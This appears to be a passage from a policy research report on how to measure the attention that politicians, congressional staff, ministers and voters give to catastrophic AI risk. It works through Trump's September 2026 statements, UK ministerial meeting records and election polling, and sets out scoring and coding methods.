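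Appointments can keep an issue in front of a leader who has moved on, because the appointee continues to send memos. A researcher should check the appointee's budget and access to the leader, since some positions are mainly for show. A promise to create a body is weaker evidence of attention than an appointment. Drudge Retort's *Trump Vows to Form 'AI Force'* (2026) summarises a post in which Trump called the existential threat from AI a hoax, but doesn't explain what the promised force would do.

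A committee chair has limited hearing days, drafting staff and markups (sessions at which the committee amends a bill and votes on it). A researcher can measure the chair's attention to catastrophic AI risk by the share of hearing days spent on it and by whether the chair has released a draft bill or scheduled a markup.

These resources were especially scarce in September 2026. The House had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said it was "working hard" on a possible AI markup. John Barrasso, the Republican whip, did not expect a vote, citing the tight timetable and other priorities. Several senators also told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch. An AI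 markup would have taken time that Cruz could have given to other bills, so scheduling one would have been better evidence of his priorities than an interview.

A committee chair who holds no hearing on AI risk may never have thought about the subject, or may have studied it and decided to block legislation. Holding a hearing doesn't necessarily mean the chair supports action, since an opponent may use one to make the case against it.

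### Why a costly act is better evidence

An afternoon with AI researchers is better evidence of a president's attention to AI risk than a sentence in a speech. A speechwriter drafts the sentence, perhaps because an agency asked for it, and the president can read it out without having thought about the subject. At the pace of Trump's UN speech, 20 words take about nine seconds. An afternoon with researchers takes hours that the president could have spent on something else, and he has to do the listening himself.

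Invented numbers show how much difference this can make. Suppose one leader in five is seriously engaged with AI risk. Of the engaged leaders, 90% mention it in a major speech and 50% spend half a day on it. Of the others, 60% mention it, because it is in the news, but only 5% give it half a day. The probability that a leader is engaged is then:

after a mention: (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

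after half a day: (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.71

A mention of AI risk barely raises the probability that a leader is engaged above the starting figure of 0.2. If a leader never mentions it, the probability falls to about 0.06, because most engaged leaders would have said something. If there is no sign of a half-day meeting, the probability falls only to about 0.12, because half of engaged leaders don't hold one either. So speeches are more useful for ruling leaders out than for finding the engaged ones.

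The time a leader spends on AI risk doesn't show whether the leader takes the risk seriously. Trump took the time to call Huang, and on the call he agreed that the danger was exaggerated.

### President Trump's statements in September 2026

In early September 2026 a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development. Trump responded repeatedly, and his statements are a good test of a coding scheme.

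This report codes officials' statements in four fields. Topic records whether a statement is about catastrophic risk or AI in general. Frequency is the number of statements an official made and the number of days on which he made them. Direction is −1 if he denies the risk or opposes action on it, 0 if his position is unclear and +1 if he favours action. Commitment is 0 for an opinion, 1 for a vague or conditional promise to act on the risk, 2 for a promise specific enough to check and 3 for action already taken.

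One post from 14 September, which appears in full in The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own*, has seven sentences.

| Sentence, in paraphrase | Topic | Direction | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president | AI rules | −1 | 0 |
| His administration has stopped AI people such as Amodei from doing bad things and will go on doing so | AI enforcement | 0 | 1 |
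| The government already has criminal and regulatory power over AI companies | AI rules | −1 | 0 |
| There is a conspiracy against AI and data centres, which pleases only China | AI in general | −1 | 0 |
| Whoever wins AI wins | Race with China | 0 | 0 |
| The United States leads and will stay ahead | Race with China | 0 | 0 |
| Traitors and leakers should beware | No policy content | none | none |

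None of these sentences mentions extinction or loss of control, so a strict coder would find nothing on catastrophic risk, although Trump was plainly answering people who had raised it. Each post, remark or speech below is therefore coded as a whole, and counts as being about catastrophic risk if it responds to warnings about that risk.

The Indian Express reported a remark Trump made at an airport in Texas, and WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports his comments at his golf resort in Ireland. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) counts six posts on 14 September, and Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) quotes one from a week later. Including the "AI Force" post and the UN speech, the total is eleven statements on six days.

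| Date | Content | Statements | Direction | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September | No concern about extinction, only about losing to China | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 13 September | "We can put guardrails", but "negative forces" are raising the issue | 1 | 0 or −1 | 0 |
| 14 September | AI takeover is a hoax, and a strong president is the only guardrail needed | 6 | −1 | 1 at most |
| 20 September (date of report) | The existential threat is a hoax, but there will be an "AI Force" | 1 | −1 | 1 |
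| 21 September | Warnings are a hoax, and law enforcement will "rein things in if we have to" | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 22 September | No global control of AI, which the Department of Justice will watch closely | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A plain mention count gives Trump eleven points in thirteen days. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, would get one or two from the same news reports, although he was writing a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that he said would address "catastrophic risks". Trump would look several times as engaged as Thune, and a campaigner might take him for the more promising ally. With direction included, Trump's total is −10 or −11. None of his promises about the danger scores above 1, and the most specific promise in his UN speech was to change AI's name in government documents.

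Trump was clearly paying attention, and he opposed what the people giving the warnings wanted. His administration was less hostile to safety measures than his posts were. In August it had introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models, and Senator Josh Hawley believed that it was already doing some testing informally. On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord on safety controls with six technology companies. Coding whether each mention supports or opposes safety measures corrects the mention count, but relying on words alone may still understate what his government would accept.

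### A scoring sheet

The sheet below records attention separately from direction and commitment. Each kind of attention scores 0 if the researcher finds no evidence of it. The example compares Trump from 10 to 22 September with Cruz up to 15 September, using only the reports cited above.

| Item | Score 1 | Score 2 | Trump | Cruz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements on catastrophic risk | One or two days in the month | Three days or more | 2 | 1 |
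| Meetings or calls on it | One | Several, or half a day | 1 | 0 |
| Summits, meetings or hearings convened | Announced | Held | 1 | 0 |
| Staff | Promised | Appointed | 1 | 0 |
| Bill, order or markup | In preparation | Text published or vote scheduled | 0 | 1 |
| **Attention, out of 10** | | | **5** | **2** |
| **Direction, −1 to +1** | | | **−1** | **+1** |
| **Commitment, 0 to 3** | | | **1** | **1** |

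These numbers are too rough to multiply together, and a difference of one point means little. The weights are arbitrary, and a published bill is probably worth more than twice as much as a television interview. Cruz's +1 is provisional. He had spoken of legislation on "catastrophic risks" and was working on Thune's bill, but nobody had published its text, and a weak federal standard that overrode state laws could leave less protection than before.

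A score of zero can reflect secrecy rather than inattention. The Altman meeting scores zero here because no one reported whether it covered catastrophic risk. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer asked that month for a classified briefing on frontier AI for all senators. Outsiders might learn that such a briefing took place, but not who listened. Researchers should note where records are missing and avoid ranking a secretive leader below an open one because of those gaps.

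Strategic statements are harder to correct for. Trump spoke weeks before the midterm elections, as warnings about AI pushed stocks down and as he prepared to receive China's president. His statements may reflect those pressures as much as his beliefs. A senator who voices alarm before an election has similar incentives. Comparing statements with later actions helps, but the actions may come too late for a campaigner who must decide now whom to approach.

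Coders will also disagree about how to count statements. Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) describes a series of three posts on the day for which RTL Today counts six. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counts occasions instead and describes that day as the third in a row that Trump had pushed back against safety rules. The sheet counts days, which avoids most of this disagreement.

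Direction needs two coders who work separately. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose one coder marks all eleven of Trump's statements as opposed, while the other marks ten as opposed and the remark in Ireland as unclear. They agree on ten of the eleven statements, or 91%. But because the first coder always chooses "opposed", chance agreement is also 91%, and kappa is zero, as if they had been guessing. A fair test of the coders would need statements from people with different views, such as Schumer and Guterres.

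The small number of leaders and speeches limits what anyone can learn from the scores. The United States has one president and one State of the Union address a year, and each chamber has only a few chairs with a say over frontier AI. Scholars who study whether speeches predict laws can use decades of addresses on many topics. Catastrophic AI risk has been a prominent issue for only a few years, so no one can yet check whether leaders who score 5 do more about it than leaders who score 2.

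## Measuring the expertise of staff and access to officials

A leader who scores 5 on that sheet may still achieve little without staff who know how to act on that interest. In a congressional office, this work falls mainly to the chief of staff and the legislative director. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) describes how these aides gather the views of voters, interest groups and party leaders, then recommend a response, such as opposing a bill or issuing a statement. A House member can employ at most 18 permanent full-time staff, who have to cover every subject Congress deals with.

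An aide who handles AI decides which of the month's reports a legislator will see. The aide also judges whether a proposal could work: whether any agency has people able to run the tests, which committees would claim the bill, and what the companies would say at a hearing. Most bills, once drafted, have to wait. An aide who keeps a draft up to date for two quiet years can hand it over in the week an accident makes the subject urgent. An office that starts drafting only then may still be working on basic definitions, such as "frontier model", when attention moves on.

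Aides seem to influence what members do, as well as what they read. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues cite Michael Malbin's fieldwork from the 1970s, which found that some aides faithfully represented their members while others promoted their own legislation. They also cite Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan, who tracked staff over time and found that members who exchanged more senior aides behaved more alike than their other characteristics would predict.

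Other research links staff to members' effectiveness as lawmakers, but it is hard to tell which causes which. A powerful committee chair attracts experienced aides, and would probably pass more bills than a newcomer even with mediocre aides. Following the same member before and after a senior aide leaves would give better evidence, though the aide may have left because the member was losing influence.

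### Counting expertise

Degrees and past jobs are the easiest signs of expertise to collect, since staff directories and professional profiles list many of them, but they are also easy to misread. Someone who studied computer science in 1998 may know less about frontier AI than a lawyer who has spent three years on chip export controls. A researcher who wants to know whether an office can handle catastrophic risk should record what each person has worked on and for how long.

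Tenure, the time someone has spent in a post, is a partial measure of expertise. The senior aides whom Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed in August 2016 had worked for their current member for about five years on average, and in Congress for nine. These aides are the most senior people in each office, so the average for all staff is probably lower.

Turnover shows how quickly a team loses what it knows. If a fraction *q* of a team leaves each year, and everyone is equally likely to go, the share of today's team remaining after *t* years is:

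share remaining = (1 − q)ᵗ

If 20% of a team leaves each year, about a third of the original members remain after five years. At 40%, about 8% remain, so hardly anyone on the team would remember why the last AI bill failed. Both rates are illustrative. Headcount matters too, because a team with stable membership can still be too small. Congressional staffing peaked in the 1980s and then fell modestly. LegBranch's *Staff have the skills to assist Congress, but they need more resources* (2018) reported that staff numbers had fallen in both chambers over the previous decade.

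Fellowships bring in outside expertise. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with knowledge of AI and other emerging technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A count of placements shows how many offices have had specialist help. It is weaker evidence of an office's priorities, because outside donors pay for the fellows and the office can accept one without spending its own budget. The number of former fellows whom the office later hires with its own budget would be better evidence, because the office could have spent that money on another employee.

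Britain and the United States keep expertise in specialised institutes. Britain has the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The usual measures of expertise are headcount and technical share, the proportion of staff who can design and run tests on a model themselves. An institute of 200 people with a technical share of 30% has 60 testers, fewer than the 70 at an institute of 100 people with a share of 70%. Measures should also count how many staff leave for AI companies, since a single departure can remove most of what an institute knows about one kind of test.

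An institute may have skilled testers but little authority to use them. According to The National Law Review, by May 2026 the American centre had begun signing voluntary agreements with developers to test models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. If a developer declines to sign, the centre's experts may be unable to test its models. A measure of government expertise should therefore record which models an institute has examined before release, and whether a minister or agency head received the results in time to act on them.

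### Asking staff about their own work

Surveys provide some information that directories lack. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, has for years asked staff how their offices deal with the public. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues report that over 90% of the staff the foundation surveyed said contact from constituents would be important in deciding the office's position. Nearly half said their office had moved resources from other work to constituent communications.

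The second figure shows mass attention using up staff attention. Every office described in Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues' interviews logged calls, emails and letters in a database by issue and position, and staff reviewed the weekly totals with the member when setting priorities. Ten thousand emails about AI would show up in those totals, but sorting them would take hours in an office with 18 employees, and the person doing it may be the one who would otherwise read the technical reports.

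Such surveys rely on self-reports, and most staff don't answer them. The foundation's response rate has been around 15%, and many offices forbid staff to take part. Aides also have good reasons to tell researchers that voters come first.

### Whether experienced staff know what voters want

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues tested that claim in a 2016 survey. They invited the chief of staff and legislative director of every House and Senate office, and 101 people from 91 offices took part, a response rate of 9.6%. Respondents used a slider to estimate the percentage of people in their member's district or state who would agree with each of five policies. The researchers compared these answers with estimates of actual opinion, mostly drawn from a national poll of around 50,000 people. They estimated opinion in each district by modelling how it varies with people's characteristics and where they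 live, then weighting the results to match the district's population.

| Policy | Actual support across districts | How staff misjudged it |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks on gun sales | 73–95% | 91% of staff guessed too low |
| Limits on carbon dioxide emissions | 50–82% | 78% guessed too low |
| Repeal of the Affordable Care Act | 39–69% | Every Democratic aide guessed too low, nearly every Republican too high |
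| Infrastructure spending | 72–86% | Nearly all Republican aides guessed too low, Democrats less so |
| A higher minimum wage | 57–90% | Nearly all Republican aides guessed too low, Democrats less so |

The guesses ranged from 0% to 100%, while actual opinion varied far less. Errors in the polling estimates can't explain this. On carbon limits, independent local polls showed that the estimates were within about seven points of the truth, but 72% of staff were off by more than that.

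How long aides had worked for the member or in Congress was unrelated to the accuracy of their guesses on any of the five policies. Aides may learn over long service how to get a bill through committee without learning anything about the voters back home. A close election also made little difference to accuracy. The guesses of aides who supported a policy and aides who opposed it differed by 17 to 36 percentage points, depending on the policy. Like people in general, these aides tended to assume that others think as they do.

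Aides were also less accurate if they relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and environmental or gun-control groups. This is only a correlation, and most of the business groups in the survey were also conservative, so the study cannot separate the two influences. Two experiments within the survey tested for a causal effect.

In one experiment, aides imagined that their office had received letters about a bill. The researchers randomly varied who had written the letters and asked how representative they were of constituents' opinions. Of the aides who read about letters from employees of a large local company, 62% called them very or somewhat representative, compared with 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from members of a nonprofit citizens' group. This is discouraging for an AI safety group planning a letter-writing drive. However, each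 version of the question went to only 17 to 36 people, and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance.

The other experiment used a list so that no aide had to admit directly to being influenced by a donor. Half the aides saw four kinds of people, such as a business representative, and said how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year, without saying which. The other half saw the same four plus a group that had donated to their member. The averages were 2.84 and 3.30, which suggests that about 45% of aides had changed their view of some policy after talking to a donor. With so few respondents, the range of uncertainty runs from just below zero to nearly 100%, so the figure is very weak evidence of how common this is.

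The researchers chose five prominent policies on which Congress had recently considered bills, which should have made public opinion easier to judge. An aide working on frontier AI has less evidence of what voters think, and the polling on California's SB 1047 showed that responses can depend on how a pollster describes the bill. If the pattern holds for AI, aides who are not worried about it will underestimate how many of their voters are, and aides who are very worried may overestimate the number.

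### Who gets a meeting

If the groups that staff listen to affect what they believe, then knowing which groups get access is useful. The British government publishes quarterly lists of ministers' meetings, with the date, the visitor and a short description of the purpose. Congress has no equivalent for members or their staff.

Lobbying registers fill part of the gap. The British register covers only consultants who lobby ministers or the most senior officials for paying clients, so a company can stay off it by using its own employees. The American register includes companies' own lobbyists and requires quarterly reports of spending, but it doesn't record individual meetings. Registration in either country is evidence of a lobbyist's effort, but not that anyone in government listened.

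A 2026 forum post by lgonza and a co-author gives the fullest British count of ministerial meetings on AI, with at least 530 across government from October 2024 to December 2025. Of these, 314 were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), where there were 8.7 industry voices for each voice from outside industry. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry. The lobbying register also showed that twelve AI organisations employed lobbying firms, with Meta, Microsoft and Amazon using three each.

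Both writers belong to the Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI, a group that briefs British politicians on extinction risk. Some ControlAI staff founded the community, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft of the post. The writers disclose all this and say that meeting companies is a normal part of a minister's job. But they published the count as part of an argument for funding ControlAI, and a large imbalance strengthens that argument.

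### Checking the British count

The government's own lists allow a partial check of the figure of 314. DSIT (2025) lists 49 meetings or events from October to December 2024 whose stated purpose mentions AI. DSIT's later lists include 69 for January to March 2025, 39 for April to June and 35 for July to September. These four quarters total 192, so the fifth would need 122 to reach 314, far more than the busiest of the other four.

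The post's count must therefore use a broader rule, which may include every meeting with an AI company, whatever the purpose. That would be defensible, since the entry for Anthropic on 13 February 2025 describes the signing of a partnership agreement without using the word "AI". The count may also include some meetings twice, because the department lists a roundtable under both names when two ministers attend, as Peter Kyle and Feryal Clark did with the creative industries on 10 March 2025.

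The ratio is harder to reproduce than the total. Sorting the 69 entries for January to March 2025 by type of visitor gives this result:

| Minister | Companies, investors and trade bodies | Universities, charities, think tanks and unions | Mixed, other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Kyle, technology secretary | 29 | 2 | 5 |
| Patrick Vallance, science minister | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Feryal Clark, AI minister | 14 | 11 | 1 |
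| **Total** | **45** | **17** | **7** |

Business outnumbered the rest by less than three to one. Another coder would classify a few entries differently, but counting the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that promotes the use of AI, as business only raises the ratio to about three to one. The 17 non-business entries are more than half of the 28 non-industry meetings that the post finds in five quarters, which suggests that the post defines "non-industry" narrowly. Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field Appendices* (2025) leaves think tanks out of its civil society category, which shows how much such definitions vary.

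Companies do get most of the meetings on the lists, but the difference between ministers is more striking. Kyle, who sat in the cabinet, had 29 entries with business and two with anyone from a university or charity. Most of those from outside business saw Clark, his junior minister, whose entries were nearly balanced. Campaigners who count meetings across the whole department could therefore report good access while barely reaching the minister who runs it.

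Other counts also show that Kyle met technology companies often. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) reports 15 meetings with seven large American AI and technology firms in the same quarter. The department's list also gives 15, excluding a large roundtable and a question-and-answer session linked to Google. Stacey and Milmo (2025), in *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms*, found that he had met people from or close to the sector 28 times in six months, nearly 70% more often than his predecessor, Michelle Donelan. The increase may reflect the two ministers' different priorities, or simply the growth of the industry.

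The imbalance also appears in the European Union. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence there, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics, a ratio of about 6.5 to 1 between industry and the other two groups combined. The Commission was then negotiating the AI Act, so companies had an unusually strong reason to ask for meetings. As in the British case, the people counting wanted to show that industry had too much access.

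A count of AI meetings is also hard to interpret without the total number of meetings ministers held. Spotlight on Corruption found that ministers at Britain's business department held 2,101 meetings between February 2023 and June 2024, almost 29 a week. The 314 meetings at DSIT average about five a week, which is a lot for one subject but may not have dominated the schedules of a team of five or six ministers.

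### Exposure and belief

The lists show only roughly what officials were exposed to. The four DSIT lists describe just four meetings as being about "AI safety", all in late 2024 and all with researchers: the Ada Lovelace Institute, Rosamund Powell, Nigel Shadbolt and Neil Lawrence. Ministers may have lost interest after that, or officials may have kept discussing the same risks under another label, since the government dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute in February 2025.

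A meeting's purpose line can leave out a lot, as it did for Anthropic's meetings with Kyle. The department lists four in early 2025, on the government's plan for AI, the partnership agreement and regulation. Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025), which used documents released under freedom of information law, reports that Kyle and Anthropic's Dario Amodei discussed the future of the international AI summits, and that Kyle explained in one of the meetings with the company why the institute had changed its name. Neither conversation appears in the list, though both would interest anyone concerned with catastrophic risk.

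Such documents are slow to obtain. In April 2025 someone requested the briefings and notes for five meetings Kyle held between July and September 2024. DSIT's *Response* (2025) came in June, nine to eleven months after the meetings, and released only part of the material.

Ministers' meeting lists also omit much of the contact between companies and government. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted 90 ministerial meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the second half of 2024, and another 47 between those companies and senior officials at DSIT and the Cabinet Office. UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025) found at least eight meetings between DSIT officials and Google in the last quarter of that year, more than with any other company. Officials draft the options that ministers choose from, so these meetings may matter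 as much as the ministerial ones.

Contacts with officials also differ greatly in value. According to Democracy for Sale, the government invited Google's AI chief to "sense check" its new AI policy within weeks of the 2024 election. Commenting on a draft policy gives far more influence than a factory visit or a panel discussion, but each would count as one contact.

The lists can also understate exposure to the case for caution. They cover outside visitors, so they would not show a minister's briefings from the AI Security Institute, even if these took place every week. Industry visitors also do not always oppose safety rules. Amodei, for example, wants slower development, but his meetings still count as industry meetings.

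Even perfect records of who said what would not show what the minister believed afterwards. If he later asks officials for advice on the point or changes a draft, that is better evidence, but researchers can rarely trace either action to one conversation.

Access to a minister can also end suddenly. In September 2025 Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in a reshuffle. The department lists eleven introductory calls between 8 and 15 September, with organisations including Apple, Meta, the chip designer ARM, the media regulator Ofcom and two children's charities. None was with a group that works mainly on catastrophic AI risk. Companies that had spent a year getting to know Kyle also had to introduce themselves again, but several had done so by the end of Kendall's first week. Civil servants usually stay through a reshuffle, so an official who already understood the risk could still send the new minister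 a memo about it.

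## Measuring public and backbench attention

Researchers can follow each of the few officials who handle AI policy. There are too many voters and backbench legislators for that, so researchers estimate their attention from polls and counts of speeches. The resulting percentages can look more exact than they are, because they depend heavily on the wording of poll questions and the search terms used to find speeches.

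### Three ways to ask about an election issue

Pollsters can ask voters to rate issues one at a time, choose a top issue from a list, or name a problem without a list. Around the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, results for AI ranged from 56% on a rating question to not being among the leading answers to an open-ended one.

The high figure comes from exit polling in which voters rated how much each issue mattered to their vote. AI and data centres were crucial for 23% and a major factor for another 33%. Together these are more than half of voters, but other issues mattered to far more of them. Roughly nine in ten said government corruption was a major factor, and CBS News (2026) reports about the same share for the cost of living.

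Respondents who rate issues one at a time can call all of them important. Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in October about sixteen issues, and 44% said AI was very important to their vote. AI ranked eleventh, just behind gun policy and just ahead of the size and scope of the federal government. The sixteen percentages add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight issues very important. If every voter had picked a top issue at random from their own eight, roughly 5% would have picked AI.

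The result also depends on which answers the pollster counts. The exit poll can support a headline of 23%, or 56% if "major factor" is included. An issue's rank is steadier, because people who call everything important raise all the issues together, but it changes with the list of issues offered. A September poll by Emerson put the war with Iran first among the factors it tested and AI regulation just behind immigration and petrol prices, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*. AI ranked much higher there than its eleventh place in the other poll, but the two pollsters had offered voters different sets of issues.

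Some rating questions ask about action instead of importance. In an AP-NORC poll described in KSAT's *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (2026), about four in ten registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for the next Congress. About eight in ten wanted the same for lowering the cost of living, and seven in ten for ending the war. Answers to this kind of question reflect whether voters want new laws as well as how much attention they pay to AI. A voter who cared a lot about AI but wanted Congress to leave it alone would give new AI laws a low priority, and so would a voter who had never thought about the subject.

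Asking voters for their single most important issue misses concerns they rank second, so a voter who put AI just behind grocery prices would not count towards AI's total. CBS News reports that when exit pollsters asked voters to pick from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes the same pattern in the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, and Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump. Sondaj AP în ziua alegerilor* gives the shares as about four in ten for the economy and three in ten for democracy. That left about three in ten for all other issues combined, so AI's share must have been small even if it was on the list.

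Some polls leave AI off the list of issues voters can choose from. In Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026), 48% of likely voters chose the economy, 17% immigration and 11% health care, with five other issues in single figures. These eight issues add up to 95% of responses, and none of them is AI. Someone who planned to vote based on AI would have had to choose another issue or say they weren't sure.

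An open-ended question is the hardest test for a new issue, because respondents must name the issue themselves. Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and leaves the answer open (Gallup, 2026). Someone who expects AI to take their job may answer "jobs", which a coder would probably count under the economy.

In July, Pew Research Center also asked voters an open question about what they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) reports that 29% named the economy, 9% government ethics and reform, and 7% immigration. AI isn't among the categories shown, which go down to 4%. The survey took place two months before the resignation at Anthropic and the argument over slowing AI down, so it can't show how those events affected public attention.

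Britain's regular series differ in the same way. The long-running Ipsos Issues Index has asked people to name the most important issue facing the country, and then any others, without showing them a list. YouGov's British tracker shows a list and lets people tick up to three. AI can appear in the Ipsos results only if people think of it themselves, and in YouGov's only if it is on the list. A rise in either series would be informative, but comparing them with each other, or with Gallup's single question, would mostly measure the difference in method.

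Sampling error can't explain gaps as large as the American ones. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) gives a margin of only 0.6 percentage points for the full sample of its election poll. The firm SSRS ran that poll for several news outlets, including the Associated Press, so NPR's and AP's figures count as one piece of evidence. Many voters are probably somewhat concerned about AI but very few put it ahead of every other issue, so AI can get 56% on a rating question and still be missing from the leading answers to an open one.

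For most campaigners, the best single measure is probably AI's rank in a rating question repeated with the same wording and the same list of issues. That rank can rise from eleventh to sixth long before AI shows up in answers to an open question. The open question is better for finding people who might change their vote.

### Who is concerned, and what they want

The share calling AI very important, 44% overall in Pew's survey, was 54% among voters who supported a Democratic candidate for Congress and 34% among those who supported a Republican. AI's rank among issues differed less, at ninth for Democratic voters and twelfth for Republican voters.

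Neither party has persuaded the public that it has the right policy. In Pew's July survey, 22% of adults agreed more with the Democrats on AI, 23% with the Republicans and 51% with neither. That was the highest "neither" figure for any of the twelve policy areas, compared with 33% for the budget deficit. Some of the 51% may want stricter rules than either party offers, others may want fewer rules, and many may not know what the parties propose. A legislator who knows only that 44% of voters call AI very important therefore knows little about which policies they want.

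Congressional staff seem to expect AI to matter very little as an election issue. In a survey published as Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior aides chose the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. Inflation got 93%, and AI and data centres together got 6%, with little difference between the parties. This 6% is not directly comparable with Pew's 44%, because the aides could name only three issues while Pew's voters could endorse all sixteen, and the aides answered six months earlier, in April. The gap therefore does not show that aides were badly out of touch in the way they were about gun checks and carbon limits in 2016. If voters had been able to choose only one issue, their answers might have matched the aides' low expectations.

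### Attention to AI is not attention to catastrophe

All these figures concern AI in general, or AI combined with something else. CNN gives the exit-poll item as "AI and data centers". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives it as "AI data centers" and reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters. CNN's wording would cover a voter worried about human extinction, while CBS's refers only to data centres. Either could also cover a voter who wants a local data centre for the tax revenue.

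So the 56% is almost no evidence of whether voters had catastrophic risk in mind. All of those voters might have been thinking about electricity bills, or many of them about loss of control, and their answers would have been the same.

Opposition to data centres is easy to separate from concern about catastrophic AI risk, because pollsters have asked about data centres directly. In Pew's October survey, 61% of registered voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres near them, and 8% liked such leaders. Even among Republican voters, about three times as many disliked such leaders as liked them. Earlier CBS polling traced public scepticism to data centres' effects on the environment and resources, which have little to do with whether a frontier model might escape human control.

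But voters don't treat the two subjects as wholly separate. CBS News found that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that these voters opposed having a data centre in their community. Voters who expected AI to help society were more open to one. General distrust of AI may be causing the local opposition, or disputes over local data centres may be making people distrust AI. We can't tell which from a single exit poll. Someone campaigning on catastrophic risk would find more potential supporters at a planning meeting in the first case.

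Worry about jobs is another large part of the mixture. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. The question covers any technology but only the worker's own job, so it would include a cashier worried about self-checkout machines and miss a plumber who feels secure but thinks AI will ruin the economy. Children's safety is also part of the mixture, since a parent who wants age limits on chatbots can call AI very important to her vote without having heard of loss of control.

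When researchers separate the harms, they find that people react to them differently. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British research group, had 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental harms scored highest, at 100, job loss scored 58, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. These scores are not percentages of people willing to act. Willingness to act also differs from concern, since someone may find extinction the most frightening harm on the list but think a petition could do nothing about it.

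In survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms. This is some evidence that the harms don't compete for public concern. They may still compete for ministers' time and committee hearings, which are much scarcer.

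Campaigners have cited a Seismic Foundation survey of over 10,000 people in five countries for the claim that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. One survey cannot show a change over time, so the claim must also rely on an earlier one. The version circulated on AI safety forums doesn't give the wording of either question or say whether the earlier survey covered the same countries.

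The 31-point drop could be real, or it could come from comparing "somewhat or very concerned" in one survey with "very concerned" in the other. The exit poll's 23% and 56% show that this difference can produce a gap of that size. Moving from a rating question to one where people choose their main worries from a list could easily have a larger effect. Until someone compares the two questionnaires using the same countries and answer options, it would be unwise to say that public concern about loss of control has halved.

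Pollsters could fix much of this cheaply. They could ask a random half of a sample to rate the importance of "AI" and the other half to rate "AI and data centres", then compare the results to see how much the added words matter. They could also ask everyone who calls AI important which consequence they had in mind. They should first ask this without a list of answers, since a list that includes extinction will remind people of extinction.

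### Counting speeches in 33 parliaments

Legislators leave a public record, so researchers can measure their attention without a survey. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, including those of the United States, Britain, India, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. They chose parliaments whose records identify individual speeches, so the sample is not random. They focused on debates in the full lower house, or the only house, and dropped procedural remarks.

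Chueri and Törnberg then searched in two stages. First, they used word lists in many languages to find any speech that might concern AI, automation or related technologies. They made the lists deliberately broad because the second stage could remove irrelevant speeches but not recover missed ones. This produced 19,411 candidates. In the second stage, they used a language model to classify whether each speech, in its original language and with the speaker's party withheld, connected the technology to work. This left 5,317 speeches.

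The model's labels closely matched the lead human coder's on 538 test speeches, with a kappa of 0.947 on whether a speech was about AI and work. On 190 speeches that the researchers picked for their difficulty, the kappa between the model and a second coder was lower, at 0.679, which is still fairly good.

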